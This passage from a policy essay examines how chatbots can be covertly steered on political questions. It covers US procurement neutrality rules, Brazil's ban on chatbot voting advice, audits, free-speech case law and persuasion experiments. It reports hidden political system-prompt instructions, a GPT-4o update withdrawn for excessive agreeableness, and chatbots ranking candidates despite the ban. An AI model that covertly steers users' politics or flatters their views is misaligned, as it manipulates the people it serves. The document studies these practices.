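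As a large customer, the government can obtain documents the public never sees, and it needs no new statute to do so. A developer that sells one model to agencies and consumers might remove a hidden instruction from both versions. However, the guidance lists the system prompt as optional, so an agency could buy an assistant without seeing the text most likely to contain a political instruction. The agency also has no duty to tell the public what it learns. The guidance exempts national security systems and doesn't bind agencies that use free open-source models. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

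An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, expresses doubt that agencies can enforce the standard, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time and has no mechanism for determining what is true. An agency could reduce the problem of varying answers by testing many of them and reading the instructions given to the model, but neither step would settle a dispute about which answer is true.

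Critics also object to letting the administration define neutrality. The order gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of the ideological bias it excludes, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). Vendors can easily tell from this example which side's ideas will cause trouble. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute cited by The New Republic, argues that such a vague standard acts as a constant threat, because companies will do more than it requires rather than find out what it means. The magazine also reports that xAI got the lowest-priced deal in the government's AI purchasing programme a couple of months after Grok spent much of a day praising Hitler. That deal came before the detailed guidance, so it is little evidence of how agencies apply the guidance now, but it does not suggest that officials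 were worried about every kind of bias.

Public opinion doesn't provide a simple definition of neutrality either. In May 2025, researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate chatbots' political answers. Even Democrats thought that nearly every major model leaned left. Of the eight companies tested, people rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, despite Musk's efforts to move Grok to the right.

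If agencies judged neutrality by such ratings, a developer might have to push its model to the right to keep a contract. It could do so with a secret instruction and call the result balance, in which case a rule against hidden ideology would have led to more hidden steering. Agencies could avoid this by checking for undisclosed political instructions, not the model's political lean. The order's exception for judgements that users can readily see would support this approach, but its title and examples point towards policing the lean itself.

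### Brazil's ban on voting advice

Brazil has banned chatbots from giving any voting advice. In January 2026 Justice Cármen Lúcia, then head of the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), warned that chatbots could lead to the "contamination" of October's presidential election, according to The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026).

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* of 3 March 2026 bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritizing candidates, campaigns or parties, even when the user asks. It also bars them from giving opinions, indicating an electoral preference, recommending a vote, or favouring or disfavouring anyone electorally, directly or indirectly.

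This rule avoids most of the problems of proof that come with the other remedies. Prosecutors do not have to prove a payment, a hidden prompt or a motive, because the answer is the violation, and anyone with an account can test for it. Brazilian digital-rights researchers Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, counted the ban among the resolution's improvements.

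Chatbots kept giving advice after the rule took effect. In April, AFP found that they were still answering questions about who the best candidate was. The most detailed comparison, *Boca de IA* (2026) by the Rio de Janeiro technology institute ITS Rio, tested seven chatbots in March, before the rule, and again in May. Researchers opened a new account on each service and asked 12 questions in separate conversations, including "Who should I vote for?" The average share of answers that ranked or prioritized candidates rose from 66% to 78%.

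Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. It had blocked electoral questions in March, but by May, after Meta had replaced the underlying model, it ranked candidates in every answer. The average for the other six chatbots fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. Claude's figure rose from 17% to 55% and DeepSeek's fell from 73% to 36%, but with so few questions, a single answer moves a chatbot's figure by eight or nine percentage points. The results give little sign that companies were obeying the ban, but they don't show that it backfired.

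Because no court had yet interpreted the rule, ITS Rio also used a strict definition and counted any ranking, whatever the criterion. It reproduces an answer in which Claude declined to name a best candidate and then listed the contenders with their poll results. If listing poll results breaks the rule, a chatbot can hardly describe an election without breaking it.

Between 24 June and 1 July, the campaign group Eko put the same 25 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI while posing as a right-wing, a progressive and a neutral voter. Some answers recommended candidates, and some changed with the voter's politics (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*).

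The resolution also requires companies to write compliance plans. On 30 July, TSE (2026) set out what the plans must contain, and by early September eleven platforms had filed them. *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that the plans mentioned ways to avoid voting recommendations.

OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) shows how a company can narrow its responsibility. The plan covers ChatGPT, including its web search and the custom versions that users create, but not the service that operators use to build their own chatbots on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also disclaims responsibility for content from other companies' apps inside ChatGPT. An operator that steered its own chatbot might still break the court's rule, but the plan would do little to prevent it. The public version omits some passages as confidential.

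On 2 September, the disinformation unit of Brazil's Superior Electoral Court told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when users asked for recommendations. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) called this assessment generous, given a new study of eight chatbots, and noted that the right prompt could still get a chatbot to choose a candidate. Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating technology companies and had asked the court about its meetings with AI platforms, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026).

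Two days before the first round on 4 October, Caparroz (2026), in *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro*, reported a survey by FGV, a Brazilian university and research institute. Chatbots avoided recommending a vote, but 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both President Lula and his rival Flávio Bolsonaro named Lula first. Caparroz didn't interpret this as political preference, and the chatbots may have started with Lula because he is the sitting president. But the resolution forbids "prioritizing" candidates even indirectly, and a prosecutor could argue that naming Lula first does so.

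By election day, chatbots seem to have become more careful about explicit endorsements without reliably meeting the rule's wider terms. A firmer conclusion would require regular tests under the same conditions and agreement on what counts as ranking. Nascimento (2026) similarly complains in *Cinco testes para chatbots eleitorais em 2026* that Brazil has the prohibition but lacks public tests of whether chatbots obey it.

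Erikson objects that a complete ban also removes useful help. Conventional voting guides, which match people's opinions with parties, tend to attract educated voters who already follow politics. A chatbot can explain the same choice at whatever level a person needs and answer follow-up questions. A supporter of the ban could reply that it still lets voters ask a chatbot what each candidate proposes. That reply works only if courts read "prioritize" and "indirectly" narrowly enough to allow a useful comparison.

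The ban is also narrower than its strict wording suggests. It protects elections, so a chatbot could probably still tell users that a tax rise would drive employers away, as long as it didn't link the claim to a candidate or party. A developer that complied fully could also still secretly instruct its chatbot to ignore certain sources.

Lawmakers could ban secret political instructions while leaving voting advice legal. Compared with a ban on voting advice, this would target covert steering more precisely and preserve helpful answers, but investigators would still have to find the instructions.

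### Letting users choose a viewpoint

If every answer must emphasize something, users could choose the emphasis openly. A Free Systems post proposes that chatbots offer a menu of political viewpoints, or lenses, so that nobody receives a slanted answer without asking for one. The post appeared a week after the federal guidance and relies on the guidance's exception for ideological judgements that users request or can readily see.

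The prototype first gives a neutral answer to a political question. The user can then ask for another answer from a declared perspective, such as libertarian or MAGA, and the program adds instructions and recommended reading for that perspective to the prompt. A commercial chatbot could show a menu of perspectives after an answer, show two perspectives side by side, or let users choose a viewpoint before they start.

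The proposal is partly a response to chatbots that guess a user's politics from past conversations and adjust their answers accordingly. Free Systems cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew the update. A model that guesses what users want to hear may also agree with their politics, and they will not know that it has chosen a side for them, whereas with a menu they at least know which side they are hearing from.

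Each design has a practical drawback. Many users may ignore an invitation that appears after they have read an answer. Side-by-side answers take longer to read, and someone has to choose which two views to include. People who choose a viewpoint in advance may forget they did and hear only their own side. Earlier research by the post's author found that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best, so many users might never open the menu.

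A company that writes its own lenses may caricature the views they represent, so Free Systems suggests inviting political groups to write them and telling users who did. The business federation could then offer an openly pro-business lens labelled with its name, as an advertisement would be.

A menu of lenses doesn't remove the hidden default. The first answer still comes from the company, and most users may stop there. Side-by-side answers would help if the steering affected only emphasis, because the pro-schools answer would include the university study that the pro-business answer left out. But if the developer had told the search tool to skip that study, it would appear in neither answer. A law that required lenses would therefore also need a rule about the instructions they all share.

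### Audits as a legal duty

An independent audit would check the assistant without relying on the developer's account. Erikson would require companies to adopt policies on elections and voting advice, then have outsiders examine the policies, the safeguards and the quality of the advice. A politically independent communications agency could oversee the audits. Where no such agency exists, universities or civil society groups could carry them out with funding and data from governments or the companies. Governments could instead make companies hire their own auditors, as the EU does for large online platforms under its Digital Services Act. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required independent audits of AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

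Audits can detect influence that the developer doesn't know about. The New Republic reports that a campaign consultant has published a guide to shaping chatbots' answers about a candidate, and that campaigns can now buy this as a service. An auditor may notice that answers about one candidate suddenly rely on a new group of websites.

Erikson accepts that most voters would never read an audit but expects the news media to pass on the important findings. That happened in the Netherlands, where the data protection authority warned voters not to rely on chatbots after finding that they recommended two of 15 parties far too often.

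To find out who caused a slant, auditors would also need access to system prompts, graders' guidelines and a dated record of changes. A law could give them that access. The federal purchasing guidance already lists some of these documents. The record of changes matters most because a developer can alter a prompt overnight and restore it before an annual audit.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. To prevent this, the regulator could appoint the auditor and bill the company. Auditors who had to pass or fail an assistant would still need a standard of neutrality, which would be disputed. They could avoid much of that dispute by publishing their measurements and any political instructions they found, and letting readers judge.

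### Beyond sponsor disclosure

Sponsor disclosure already covers paid steering and, in theory, steering that a government requires. Published rules, neutrality conditions and bans also cover the cases it misses, each under different conditions.

| Remedy | Cases it adds | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published instructions | Owner's steering, and operator's steering beyond campaigns | Operators must publish too, and nobody leaves out the relevant line |
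| Neutrality condition | Owner's steering, and operator's steering beyond campaigns | A government is buying the system |
| Ban on voting advice | Owner's steering, operator's steering beyond campaigns, source seeding and unintended slant | The answer favours a candidate or party |
| Choice of viewpoint | Part of owner's steering and unintended slant | Users compare answers, and no shared instruction filters the sources |
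| Independent audits | Source seeding and unintended slant, plus owner's and operator's steering | Auditors can see the instructions as well as the answers |

Small operators are the hardest to cover. The America First Policy Institute's proposal applies only to the largest developers, and a full audit would cost far more than a shop's help-desk chatbot. A cheaper rule would require every operator to keep its system prompt and give it to a regulator that had grounds to ask for it.

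## The free-speech case against regulation

A regulator that asks for the system prompt of a shop's chatbot is asking for the shop's instructions on what the chatbot should say. American civil-liberties groups and free-market think tanks argue that the Constitution leaves governments little room to police such instructions. They rely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting freedom of speech. The amendment doesn't bind private companies, so Grok's users can't invoke it against xAI, but xAI can invoke it against a law on political steering. It also limits laws that compel disclosure by making speakers state things they would rather leave out.

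Most of the argument comes from responses to the FTC's proposal to treat undisclosed ideological steering as deception. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both oppose FTC regulation of AI assistants' political answers, though they disagree about much else. The ACLU defends state laws against algorithmic discrimination, for example, while R Street wants Congress to limit state AI laws.

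### Steering as editing

The case begins with how developers build models. Developers can't turn a newly trained model into a useful assistant without deciding which answers are better, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) explain in a joint submission. A regulator therefore has no unsteered version to restore. In the tax example, even the chatbot with no political instructions reported both sides and left the choice to the resident because somebody had at some stage preferred answers of that kind.

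The courts already protect newspaper editors and social media companies when they make choices similar to those AI companies make about their assistants' answers. Lawyers for the ACLU (2026) compare OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells ChatGPT to avoid gore and rely on reputable sources, with platforms' rules on hate speech and misinformation. Keith Fentonmiller makes the same point in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026): "What the FTC calls 'steering' is what the Supreme Court calls editing."

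The joint submission applies the same policy to newspapers as a hypothetical. The FTC would announce that newspapers promise the truth and that readers believe them. Any paper that put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy would then have to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer, and the FTC would decide whether the disclaimer was good enough. In 2004, the FTC turned down a similar request from activists to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, replied that the agency would have to evaluate the news itself, a task the First Amendment leaves to the public. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, says the FTC has no more business judging the objectivity of AI services than that of encyclopedias or cable news.

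On this view, a regulator that polices steering becomes a judge of political truth. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, argue that officials would have to compare each company's stated ideology with its code and its model's answers, then decide whether the company's description of itself was adequate. They see no more reason to do this for chatbots than for video games, which often carry political messages that nobody discloses before the sale. Players learn about those messages from reviews, and chatbot users can look up published tests of bias.

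The critics also worry that a later commission could use the power to decide that a model's treatment of climate science, vaccine safety or American history suppressed accuracy. Mike Masnick already sees this danger in the present FTC. He predicts in Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) that it will use the policy to punish answers that Trump's supporters dislike.

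Even an openly partisan chatbot might face a false-advertising case. Fentonmiller gives the example of Truthly, which advertises its Catholic outlook and disclaims impartiality but also promises users the truth. The FTC could find the two messages confusing and rule the disclaimer ineffective, leaving the company open to a claim over the chatbot's religious answers.

These arguments are persuasive against a legal standard of accuracy or balance, but less so against a rule about hidden instructions. Suppose a newspaper promised to consider every letter it received but secretly threw away those from one party's supporters. An official could prove the newspaper lied without judging any of its articles. An official could likewise prove that a developer's system prompt contradicts its advertising without judging the chatbot's answers. The video game comparison is also weaker against such a rule,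 because a reviewer can play the whole game, while someone testing a chatbot sees its answers but not what it was told to leave out.

Some opponents accept much of this. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation agree that the FTC may pursue false claims about what a product does, and they think a law requiring companies to disclose system prompts might be constitutional. Purnell and Thierer are more doubtful. They can't see what notice of a model's "ideological ends" would satisfy both consumer law and the Constitution, beyond the disclaimers that most chatbots already carry.

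### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

A chatbot has no constitutional rights of its own. At a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, started with users' rights and deliberately left the AI companies' own rights until last. People today have a right to read Aristotle, he said, even though Aristotle is long dead and has no right to free speech. They also have a right to use tools for speech, which is why a state can't target newspapers by taxing ink and paper. Megan Iorio of EPIC said more cautiously that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it isn't.

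The closest Supreme Court ruling is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Texas and Florida laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back for further analysis, but the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and ranks other people's posts. It added that a state could not justify interfering by saying it wanted a fairer mix of views, since it is "no job for government to decide what counts as the right balance". In comments to the FTC, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP (2025)) cited the ruling's warning about governments that alter private speech to achieve their own "speech nirvana".

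Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether content moderation by AI always reflects a human choice. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm carries out their choice. But if they ask an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave the tool to determine what that means, it is less clear that any human being has chosen to exclude a message. The majority had also left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' online behavior.

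In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida relied on Barrett's concurrence when ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI after her teenage son, who had formed an attachment to its chatbots, died by suicide. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. But she would not yet hold that the chatbots' output was speech, because the company had likened it to video games and social media without explaining how they were similar. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), called her reliance on Barrett misplaced and urged an immediate appeal. Lyons (2026) recounts in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the case settled before such an appeal. Lyons believes that established principles protect many chatbot outputs.

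Later rulings are mixed. The ACLU cites two federal district court decisions that protected AI-generated political speech, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in California and *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026) in Hawaii. In both cases satirists were defending material that people make with AI and publish themselves, so the human speaker was easy to identify. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes the decision for protecting a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and a victim's widow is contesting it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Columbia Journalism Review's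 *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) reports that courts have yet to give definitive guidance.

Covert steering may be the easiest kind of chatbot output to classify as speech, which is a problem for those who want to regulate it. The Knight Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* borrows a test from copyright law, under which a person has a stronger claim to be the author of an output the more predictably it follows from their choices. A developer who tells an assistant to stress the costs to employers has chosen a message and can expect to see it in the answers. Barrett's doubt hardly applies to that case, though it applies much better to unintended slant, which nobody chose.

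Opponents of regulation would probably persuade a court that an owner's political instruction is protected expression. The government could still win, because the First Amendment allows some regulation of protected speech. Its chances depend heavily on which legal standard the court applies.

### Four standards for compelled disclosure

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts use for laws compelling speech. A fourth, called exacting scrutiny, comes from campaign finance cases.

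| Standard | Where courts use it | What the government must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that restrict or compel speech because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| Exacting scrutiny | Disclosure of who pays for political activity | A substantial relation to a sufficiently important interest, and narrow tailoring |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
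| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial notices about a company's own goods or services | A reasonable relation to a substantial interest, and no undue burden |

Exacting scrutiny comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). The Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending but upheld rules requiring campaigns and others to disclose their contributions and spending, partly because voters benefit from knowing where a candidate's money comes from. It drew the same distinction in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), where five of the nine justices voted to let corporations spend their own money on elections and eight voted to uphold the rules that made a conservative group put its name on advertisements for a film attacking Hillary Clinton. The Court reasoned that a disclaimer doesn't stop anyone from speaking and helps voters decide how much weight to give the speaker.

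*Citizens United* gives supporters of sponsor disclosure their best reply to the free-speech case. The business federation could still pay for slanted answers about the tax, and the developer could still deliver them, as long as the resident learned who had paid. Her interests as a listener count in favour of disclosure, because it gives her more information and removes none.

The government can't demand names just because they might be useful. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. California said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it collected them from tens of thousands of charities and seldom used them to start an investigation. The ruling added a requirement that disclosure rules be narrowly tailored, though the state doesn't have to choose the least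 burdensome method.

Sponsor notices have continued to survive this tougher test. Federal appeals courts sided with Rhode Island in *Gaspee Project v. Mederos* (2021), over a law that makes groups list their largest donors on election advertisements, and with San Francisco in *No on E v. Chiu* (2023). San Francisco's rule goes further by requiring advertisements about ballot measures to name a committee's main donors and, if a donor is itself a committee, that committee's donors too. Disclosing the federation's interest in the tax vote would hardly be more difficult than following San Francisco's rule.

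The main precedent against regulation also concerns a school tax. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a proposed school levy, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for omitting her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with her, citing a long tradition of anonymous pamphlets and the risk of retaliation against unpopular authors. A resident who built a small chatbot at her own expense to argue against such a tax would have a similar claim. A federation that pays a developer to influence thousands of answers looks much more like the advertisers in *Citizens United*. A legislature would still be wise to exempt individuals and trivial sums.

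Outside campaign finance, courts might judge a disclosure rule for developers by the more lenient *Zauderer* standard. Philip Zauderer, a lawyer, had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information because it was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and its absence could mislead people.

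*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called *NIFLA*, limited that rule. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic. Lower courts have since disagreed about what makes a fact controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, allowed a city to require notices about radiation from mobile phones, but that courts rejected cancer warnings for the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk. They suggest that judges may be more comfortable with notices that explain how a product works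 than with ones that imply it is harmful.

A tax rise is a controversial subject, but a notice that the federation paid the developer would state a plain fact about the developer's product. *NIFLA* doesn't make clear whether the subject or the disclosed fact has to be uncontroversial. If the subject has to be, few political notices could rely on *Zauderer*, and the government would have to defend most of them under a stricter standard.

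### Two disputes from 2026

xAI is contesting a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company argued that California was indirectly trying to influence its models' viewpoints. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought it probably regulated commercial speech because it gave customers facts for comparing products. Some customers might use those facts to avoid a model they suspected of political bias, and Bernal considered them entitled to.

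The judge chose intermediate scrutiny over *Zauderer*, though, and saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. As the case develops, xAI may show that general summaries do little for consumers or that the law requires more than necessary. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Not all free-speech advocates support the company. *xAI v. Bonta* (Knight Institute, 2026) describes a brief by the Knight Institute at Columbia University, which argues that the public needs more transparency about AI to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

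In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court considered a challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, for minors. The challenger was a Colorado counsellor who only talked with clients. Sayyed, the former FTC official, cites the ruling to argue that a law targeting a viewpoint is presumptively unconstitutional even when it applies to a licensed professional speaking to one client, and that a state can't avoid that result by calling the speech something else.

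A chatbot also talks to one person at a time, so a legislature could not avoid the First Amendment by calling political answers a consumer service. But Sayyed also cites *Chiles* for the point that fraud remains one of the few traditional categories of speech the government may regulate by content without automatically facing strict scrutiny, so the ruling would do little to protect a developer that lied about its instructions.

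### Duties on the company that carries the message

Most of these campaign finance cases concerned people who paid for a message. A law on steered chatbots would usually place the duty on the developer or operator that delivers the message, and courts have been warier of imposing duties on those who deliver messages.

After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland passed a law requiring large websites, including those of newspapers, to publish the buyer and price of each political advertisement and keep records for state inspectors. In *Washington Post v. McManus* (2019), a federal appeals court blocked enforcement against the newspapers that had sued. It objected that the law burdened the sites rather than the advertisers, and that a publisher could avoid the burden by refusing political advertisements, as Google had already done in Maryland. The law also suited its purpose poorly,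 since the Russian campaign had relied heavily on unpaid posts.

Broadcasters have had less success. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld a federal duty to keep public records of requests to buy political airtime. Stations have federal licences and have long had such duties, and courts give the government more latitude over them than over newspapers. Lawmakers therefore can't assume that courts would uphold a broadcasting rule if it were applied to chatbots.

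But a developer that sells slanted answers is in a weaker position than the newspapers in *McManus*. The newspapers only ran advertisements that others had written, whereas the developer agrees to the deal, writes the hidden instruction and supplies the model that composes the answer. It also controls the only screen where the resident could see a notice in time. If the law leads the developer to refuse the federation's money, a court might count that as lost political speech, but the federation could still make its case in openly sponsored material.

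*McManus* is a more serious obstacle to regulating source seeding. A law requiring chatbots to repeat the sponsor's name from every web page they used would burden developers that had no dealings with the sponsor and might not know it existed. Record-keeping rules also need care, because California lost the charity case over information it wanted only for its own files. A requirement to keep every political instruction would be easier to defend if regulators could demand to see an instruction only when they had evidence of undisclosed payment.

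In a related case, *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required large social media companies to report how their policies dealt with categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law because the reports would make companies express views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". But the judges suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies.

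### Naming the sponsor, disclosing the instruction and staying neutral

A duty to name a paying sponsor is the rule most likely to survive in an American court. It requires a short factual statement, doesn't restrict the answer itself, and doesn't require officials to judge whether the answer is fair. If the instruction concerns a candidate or a ballot measure, the government can cite the line of cases from *Buckley* to *No on E*. Extending the duty to bills before a legislature is somewhat riskier because those cases are about elections, although in *United States v. Harriss* (1954) the Supreme Court let Congress require paid lobbyists to disclose who was funding them. A year-round duty covering every contested social issue would be much harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

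Disclosing the instruction comes second, and its chances depend on the law's wording. A law could require the developer to show users the relevant text of its system prompt. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think this might survive a constitutional challenge because the text already exists and the company wouldn't have to take a position. They also cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. That support helps to answer the claim that the information is useless to consumers, though it doesn't make the law constitutional.

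The main difficulty with this milder version is that, if writing a system prompt is editing, requiring a company to publish the prompt is like requiring a newspaper to publish its editor's memos. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a man suing for libel question a television producer about his editorial decisions. But it said that a law opening the editorial process to inspection merely to satisfy curiosity or serve some general public interest would be unconstitutional. The government would need a more specific reason, such as evidence that hidden instructions had misled users. It might also have to protect trade secrets, which xAI has already cited in objecting to the training-data law.

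The alternative is an intent disclosure. A notice that the assistant has instructions to stress the costs to employers could count as a factual summary, but "This assistant puts ideology ahead of accuracy" almost certainly could not. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare the second kind of statement to compelled professions of belief and cite a 2015 appeals court ruling against making a company "publicly condemn itself". The ACLU objects that the FTC's open-ended standard for disclosures would give the agency too much discretion over editorial choices. Sayyed thinks the FTC could avoid the constitutional problem by promising to accept an accurate, factual description.

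A company that has misled its users is easier to regulate. If a developer advertised that nobody pays to influence its answers when the federation had paid to do so, requiring a notice that corrects the false claim would be close to the original purpose of *Zauderer*. A universal duty to publish political instructions would also cover developers that have promised nothing, so the government would need to justify it on broader grounds.

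A duty to stay neutral would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge. Officials could enforce it only by examining answers and deciding which views deserved more space, the kind of rebalancing that the Supreme Court rejected in *Moody*. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court likewise struck down a Florida law giving candidates a right to reply to newspaper attacks, even though Florida argued that a few owners had come to dominate the press. A strict version of Brazil's ban on voting advice would face similar constitutional problems in the United States because it forbids speech about who should win an election. The government has more freedom as a customer. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation concede that it may well be allowed to set ideological conditions for models it buys, but they object to extending those conditions to everyone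 else's models.

### The European comparison

Purnell and Thierer find it ironic that the Trump administration condemns European regulation of online speech as censorship while proposing to police chatbots itself. European human rights law gives governments more room to restrict speech than American law does. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are "necessary in a democratic society". Judges mostly ask whether a restriction is proportionate. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld, by nine votes to eight, a complete British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, even for an animal welfare group. Requiring a chatbot to name its sponsor would interfere with speech far less. Neutrality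 rules also stand a better chance in Europe than in the United States. In *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), the same court allowed Moldova to revoke the licence of a television channel that had repeatedly broken a legal duty to keep its news politically balanced. Both rulings depended partly on the influence of broadcasting, so they don't settle how the court would treat a chatbot that answers one user at a time and only when asked.

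## How far a steered chatbot moves political opinions

Anyone arguing that chatbots should be regulated as strictly as broadcasting needs evidence that chatbots can change people's minds. Researchers have been collecting that evidence since 2024.

In most experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to argue for a position and measure how far people move towards it. In a smaller number, people ask an ordinary-looking assistant for information and get answers with a slant they didn't ask for. Covert steering is of this second kind, because a resident who asks about the income tax believes she is getting information. There is much less evidence on unrequested slant. Five studies of it had about 5,100 participants in total, while three projects on chatbots told to persuade had more than 86,000.

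### Chatbots told to argue a side

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed 19 language models to persuade 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for an average of nine minutes. On average, people who talked to a persuading model agreed with its position 9.4 points more than a control group did. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would produce a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

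Anyone who can write a system prompt can get much of this effect. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also used special training to increase the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o.

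The models persuaded mainly by making many checkable claims, which did not have to be false to work. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A rule against false statements would therefore do little about the steered chatbot in the tax example, which said nothing untrue. In practice, though, nearly 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate.

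Opinions of well-known candidates move less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 0–100 scale, and rose most among people who had opposed that candidate. The team ran a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs and got double-digit shifts, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, so the Massachusetts result is the better guide to a vote on an income tax.

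Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). People who are steered covertly have no such warning, so these figures may understate the effect of covert steering. But they may also overstate it, since an openly persuasive chatbot can argue more forcefully than one that has to appear neutral.

About a third of the effect remained after a month in the American experiment, as did 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found recent models more persuasive than a group of skilled humans that included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated the same issues again. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9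 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A steered conversation in spring may therefore have little effect by an autumn election unless the user keeps talking to the chatbot.

People who change their minds don't always act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that the fact-heavy conversations that shift opinions best were less effective at getting people to act. They also had Claude and professional fundraisers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised about 21 pence more per person than a control conversation, and the fundraisers about 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half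 months later.

### Slant that nobody asked for

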